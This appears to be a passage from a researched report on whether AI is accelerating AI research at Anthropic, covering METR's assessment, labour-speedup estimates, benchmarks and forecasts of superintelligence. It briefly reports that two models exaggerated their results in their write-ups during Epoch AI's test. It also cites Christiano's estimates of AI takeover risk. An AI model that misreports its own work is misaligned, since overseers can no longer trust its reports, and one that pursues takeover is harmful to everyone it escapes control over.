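A change in training methods might also explain the speedup. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have had the same one-time speedup from reinforcement learning, only later. If AI coding agents had added a separate doubling, the industry's best models might now be improving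 four times as fast as they did before 2024, but they are not.

This fits METR's view that other factors were important in late 2025, but is harder to reconcile with METR's view of October 2026. One test would be whether OpenAI's models speed up a second time now that its researchers use coding agents heavily.

METR's reasons for crediting AI might help to settle the question, but Anthropic redacted them. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder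 to check.

METR also disclosed some problems with the process. Anthropic had agreed to a check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but ended it before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic's own estimates had been lower, but were rising. In April 2026, it wrote that the speedup from AI was well short of a doubling. In August, it wrote in its public risk report that the speedup was "not yet" a factor of two. The private version had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR used one of the leading indicators in the private version to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

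A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for it. The company reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

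### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

A company whose models improve twice as fast must have more than doubled the speed of its research work. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR, but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Effective compute grows through better algorithms and more training compute, and AI has sped up only the work on algorithms. If each source used to provide half of the progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, training compute still provides half a year's worth of progress each year. To reach two years' worth in total, algorithms have to provide one and a half, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to provide 60% of the progress, they would need to improve about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens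 the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that its pace grows with the square root of each. Without extra growth in computing, labour would therefore have to speed up 4 to 9 times for software progress to speed up 2 to 3 times.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers have to keep speeding up to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, the necessary speedup may be about tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less.

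The result depends heavily on the square root. The production function for research gives these labour speedups before any allowance for harder ideas:

| Assumption | Labour speedup needed for software to go twice as fast | Labour speedup needed for software to go three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Labour has a weight of 0.55, ρ = 0 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Equal weights, ρ = 0 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| Equal weights, ρ = −0.2 | 4.5 | 12 |
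| Equal weights, ρ = −0.5 | 5.8 | 42 |
| Labour has a weight of a third, ρ = 0 | 8 | 27 |

Cotra's tenfold figure is a serial speedup. She compares it to a time warp in which Anthropic's researchers get ten days for every day outside. Because of the parallel penalty, that is worth much more than having ten times the staff. With a penalty exponent of 0.5, a company would need 100 times as many people to get the same effect. AI does some of the work, and the result is as useful as if the researchers were thinking ten times faster.

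### What the staff report

Anthropic's employees voted with emoji in informal Slack polls on how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their own work. The average in October 2026 was about 12 times. Cotra thought this was surprisingly close to her tenfold estimate, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned whether software developers could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The tools are much better now, and Anthropic's staff have far more experience with them, so AI may be speeding up their work, as the polls suggest. The size of the speedup is more doubtful. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only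 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Much of the speedup may go into work that people would otherwise have skipped because it wasn't worth much.

METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

Code offers a check that doesn't rely on people's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, worked out what it would mean if the new code were as good as the old. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, then:

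research output per researcher = 8^0.5 = 2.83 times the earlier level

Kwa's result hardly changes if coding and other work are somewhat harder or easier to substitute for each other. If coding is a bottleneck, researchers will mostly use AI to free up time for other work, so AI must have made coding far faster for code output to rise eightfold. If more code can easily replace other work, researchers will spend more of their time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough to produce the same rise. The two effects nearly cancel when code output has risen about eightfold.

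The quality of the code matters more. Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code, and to about 2 if AI code is also 1.83 times as wordy. Overall, he guessed that coding agents alone had made researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold gain in productivity is far below tenfold. By his simplest formula, researchers who became ten times as productive through coding alone would merge 100 times as much code. If they merged only eight times as much, AI would also have to make the rest of their work 12.5 times faster. The gain could have been higher by the October polls, because his estimate is for the spring, stronger models came out in between, and AI also helps with some of the work he left out. But to go from 2.5 to 10, productivity would have had to double twice in about five months.

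In April, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gave a useful test for claims of this kind. If AI gives a company a fourfold serial speedup, the company should be indifferent between keeping the AI and having its technical staff do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour without it. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached a fourfold speedup. Cotra's estimate implies that Anthropic was well past that level six months later.

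Estimates of how much AI has sped up research labour differ by a factor of about four. A tenfold speedup is possible, but that estimate relies on a simple model and an emoji poll, and the estimate based on code output is smaller.

### What agents do without people

AI working alone has produced much less impressive results in public tests. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

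In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from research that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

Systems this weak at research could still double a company's progress, because they don't have to do whole projects to make people much faster. Suppose 90% of a researcher's time goes on writing code and running experiments, and AI makes all of that almost instant. By Amdahl's law, the researcher becomes about ten times as fast. The AI might still produce nothing useful alone if it couldn't do the other 10%, such as deciding which idea to try or noticing that a result is wrong.

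METR similarly found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could happen soon. A researcher who can test many more ideas will probably find more improvements even if AI never suggests a good one. Many small improvements can also speed up a company's progress, whereas Epoch AI's test required a single substantial invention.

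Resources may also explain some of the difference. Anthropic's employees use internal models that outsiders can't test, and OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents each spend thousands of dollars on computing in a single day.

Both tests are evidence against treating Anthropic's speedup as the work of a thousand tireless AI scientists. They don't show that AI can't do research. Epoch AI tested only one invention and Kirgis and colleagues tested only two questions, so AI might have done better on other problems. But if people still have to choose the ideas and catch the mistakes, running a million more copies of the AI would mostly give them more results to check.

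### Tasks that take a working week

The systems are nevertheless improving quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of these tasks has been doubling every 3.6 months.

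METR also added tasks that need more judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to train models for this kind of work because a computer can't easily check it. Weak judgement also held agents back when they worked alone.

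These abilities are harder to measure on longer tasks. METR needs people to do a task to set a time for it, and having ten people attempt a month-long task would take ten months of skilled labour. For some tasks, no one succeeds and METR has to estimate the time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

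Even when the trend is steady, a doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress, so it can't be read directly as a doubling of research ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, and found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

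Benchmarks also differ from the work people give AI, which is messier, with unclear goals and results that can't be checked automatically. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

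Anthropic's index has a related problem. As models get close to full marks on its benchmarks, they have less room to show further gains. Researchers can add harder tests, but the ones that matter most for research often need an expert to judge the answers.

### Nineteen doublings

The speedups measured or estimated so far cover only a few of the 20 doublings in a millionfold increase:

| What has sped up | Speedup | Doublings so far | Doublings left |
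|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, with all developers' models included (METR) | 1.4 | 0.5 | 19.4 |
| Progress at Anthropic, main analysis (METR) | 1.9 | 0.9 | 19.0 |
| Research labour at Anthropic, from code output (Kwa) | 2.5 | 1.3 | 18.6 |
| Research labour at Anthropic, from the pace of progress (Cotra) | 10 | 3.3 | 16.6 |
| Research labour at Anthropic, from staff polls | 12 | 3.6 | 16.3 |

The uncertainty in METR's estimate makes little difference to how far Anthropic is from a million-fold speedup. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.1 times its earlier rate, its rate would have to double another 19.8 times, and if it is progressing at 2.9 times, another 18.4 times.

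Under Cotra's square-root assumption, each doubling in the pace of software progress takes four times as much labour if the computing for experiments stays the same. Nineteen more doublings would take about 275 billion times as much labour as Anthropic has now, even if new ideas got no harder to find.

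## Forecasts of when larger speedups will come

In November 2026, several prominent forecasters warned that superintelligence, AI that does almost everything much better than people, could be about a year away. Other experts don't expect AI to outperform most professionals at office work until around 2050. Some of the gap is real disagreement, but some arises because the forecasts are about different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes between the dates when AI takes over AI research, when it can do everything better than people, and when it transforms the physical world.

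Few forecasters give a rate of progress as well as a date, and only the rate determines how many years of progress fit into a calendar year. A company could hand all its research to AI and then find that progress was five times as fast, or five hundred times.

### When AI could take over AI research

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI can do all of a leading company's coding by March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimated with wide margins of error that superintelligence would follow about a year later, even if the computing used for training stopped growing.

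Their group, the AI Futures Project, has revised its dates several times since. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) forecast when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) changed the dates only slightly.

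Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a large revision to their forecasts on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The group also put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

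They changed their minds mainly because of METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. From this they estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They then used several methods to work out a new date:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
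|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's main model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

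The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent, because most use data from Anthropic. The 1.7 estimate is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall speedup were only 1.3, and if AI supplied 80% of that increase, AI alone would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. When the group also required its model to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May, it gave a date later than February.

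Another weakness of the last method is that it discards the runs that did not fit but keeps the model, which gave less than a 4% chance to what the group believes has happened. If the model failed because its structure is wrong, the remaining runs have the same fault. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

Other people who follow the field have also moved their forecasts earlier, though not always by as much. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that AI might match the best AI researchers within a couple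 of years, or even a couple of months, and that he expected superintelligence by 2030.

### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra estimated that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. If the acceleration compounds, she wrote, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She thinks it is reasonable to expect by default that researchers will keep getting faster as AI improves, but she describes the tenfold estimate as very uncertain.

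In September, Cunningham and colleagues examined whether the acceleration compounds and concluded that the feedback was probably still too weak to sustain itself. METR's finding is a reason to doubt their conclusion, since the feedback may be stronger than they estimated. But the finding doesn't overturn their conclusion, because AI could double the pace of progress once without each improvement leading to a bigger one.

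In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, said in an interview that the chance of superintelligence within a year was perhaps one in three if developers did not slow down (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

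A week earlier, Christiano had opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when people can no more stop them than one person could stop the US military (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He put that risk near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

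METR's finding also influenced Christiano, as did the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. These results are strong evidence that AI can have new ideas, but weaker evidence about research that depends on experiments.

Christiano's warnings don't depend on research going a million times faster, or even a hundred times. If AI were better than people at almost everything, it could be very dangerous even if progress were much slower than that. So his one-in-three chance is not an estimate of how likely the million-year claim is.

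### Why others expect it to take longer

Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that predictions about superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go. Many sceptics accept the first claim but doubt the second.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Still, both thought their probabilities were fairly close and that even the lower one was high enough to justify serious planning.

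Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings, but became less comfortable doing so after the AI Futures Project used them to predict superhuman research in 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that evidence about AI research is little guide to the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything. That step might require data from medicine, law or management that work on algorithms can't supply, but the AI Futures Project treats it as just another research milestone.

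Tadepalli is right that METR's measurements can't settle this, because METR studied progress inside one AI company. A superhuman AI researcher might find a way to learn a profession from far fewer examples, which would make the missing data matter less. But nobody has shown that such a method exists, and Tadepalli does not claim to know whether the lack of data will be a serious obstacle.

Tadepalli also thinks that more computing for experiments probably caused part of Anthropic's speedup. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training, but a company can also progress faster by running more experiments. To the extent that this happened, AI caused less of the speedup, and extrapolations that assume AI caused most of it give dates that are too early. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

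Some AI users doubt the forecasts because they see nothing like a tenfold speedup in their own jobs. Patel responds to this complaint in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), agreeing that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. These users' experience may also be weak evidence about speedups at AI companies, whose staff have stronger models and far more computing.

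Large panels of experts give much later dates. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

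This definition of AGI is demanding. The system has to be on sale and outperform nine out of ten professionals in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their valuable tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. A company could automate its own research years before selling such a system. The panel also answered six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

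Users of the forecasting site Metaculus set another demanding test for AGI, which includes general robotic abilities. In February 2026, they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year earlier.

### Forecasts of a rate

METR (2025) ran one of the few surveys that asked how much faster AI would progress. With the Forecasting Research Institute, it questioned ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. It published the results in August.

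Survey respondents were asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Six years of progress would have to happen in two. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, for example, it would have to grow a millionfold in those two years, but progress would still be only three times as fast as before.

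The experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI did better than people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. The experts thought a threefold speedup was more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters doubted there would be such a speedup even then.

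METR described the survey as a pilot and warned that some of its results were fragile. With eight experts, one or two different answers could change the median considerably, and some participants seem to have misunderstood the questions. On some questions, participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

Events since then have made the threefold speedup look more likely. The two-year period has to begin by the start of 2027, and Anthropic was already progressing about twice as fast in October 2026 as in 2024 and 2025. AI had also been improving faster since 2024 than in the survey's comparison period, so Anthropic may be closer to a threefold speedup than the doubling suggests. But the faster pace would have to last for two full years.

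METR also asked participants how likely certain extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, would be if AI progress became ten times as fast. It did not ask how likely that acceleration was. The experts gave each event a much higher chance than the superforecasters did, so the two groups disagreed about the effects of faster AI progress as well as its likelihood.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to become good at coding first and then at AI research, but they disagreed about what would happen next and when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers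 at the leading companies.

The 25 were not a representative sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement. People who already took the idea seriously were probably more likely to agree to an interview. Company researchers may also see evidence that academics don't, or may be more optimistic about the work they chose.

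Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for their own use. If that happens, outside forecasters will have even less information than they had from METR's redacted report.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress over the past two years. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but the events they had expected within six months mostly happened within six to 18 months.

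The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made similar errors. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a new model reached the experts' 2030 forecast for a coding benchmark soon after the survey closed in December 2025. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI 2027 team graded their team's predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75%.

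| Forecast | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |
| 33% on hard problems from the LiveCodeBench Pro coding benchmark by the end of 2030 | Median expert, late 2025 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| 3.4-hour software tasks completed 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Median expert, spring 2026 | 3.1 hours before the survey closed |
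| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025 | AI 2027, April 2025 | 74.5% |
| $38 billion in annualised revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | AI 2027, April 2025 | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |

Some of these misses are less dramatic than they look. The model that scored 33% on the coding benchmark solved five of the 15 problems, while the best earlier models had solved three between them.

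Forecasters did worst on mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes.

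Cotra's forecasts for software show how hard it is to correct such an error. In January 2026, the best model had about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person five hours. She expected that task length to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) raised her guess to more than 100 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By the autumn, the best models had reached about 40 hours. That is at the top of her January range but well below her March guess, so she may have overcorrected, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

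Forecasters have made their largest errors on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected AI to handle software tasks about four times as long when checking was easy and took few resources, but the actual figure was around 20. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

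In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI 2027 team judged that AI was speeding up software research less than their scenario had predicted. By November, the team thought that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. AI may have improved that much in nine months, but part of the change probably comes from how hard the speedup is to measure. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

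### From a doubling to a thousandfold

A forecaster can be right about the next doubling in the pace of software progress for reasons that have no bearing on the twentieth. Suppose two people in 2025 disagreed about how well research labour can replace computing. Both gave labour and computing equal weights in the production function for research, but one set ρ, which reflects how easily one can replace the other, to 0 and the other set it to −0.2. Doubling the pace of software progress would take 4 times the labour under the first assumption and 4.5 times under the second, and the measurements of 2026 are far too rough to show which is right. A thousandfold pace would take a million times the labour under the first assumption. It would be impossible under the second, because progress could never go more than 32 times as fast without more chips.

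The same problem affects Cotra's extrapolation. On her square-root assumption, a millionfold pace would require about 275 billion times today's research labour. Even if the labour speedup grew tenfold every year, reaching that level would take more than 11 years. People who expect an intelligence explosion think the growth will accelerate, so it could take much less time. But we can't tell from a year or so of faster progress at one company how sharply growth will accelerate or when it will stop accelerating.

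None of these forecasts gives a probability for a speedup of a thousandfold or more. The largest speedup with a probability attached is 30 times the usual pace, from Davidson and Houlden, who give a 10% chance that ten years of AI progress will fit into four months. Ho gives a 15% chance that software will improve 100,000-fold in a year, which would be five years of software progress at his estimate of a tenfold gain in a normal year.

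The largest specific rate comes from the AI 2027 team, whose scenario has algorithms improving about 2,000 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone by the time AI becomes superintelligent. The team gave no separate probability for that rate, which would still have to double about nine more times to reach a million. It also might not last long. Even on Davidson and Houlden's highest estimate of how much software can improve, research at 2,000 times the usual pace would reach that limit in about six days.
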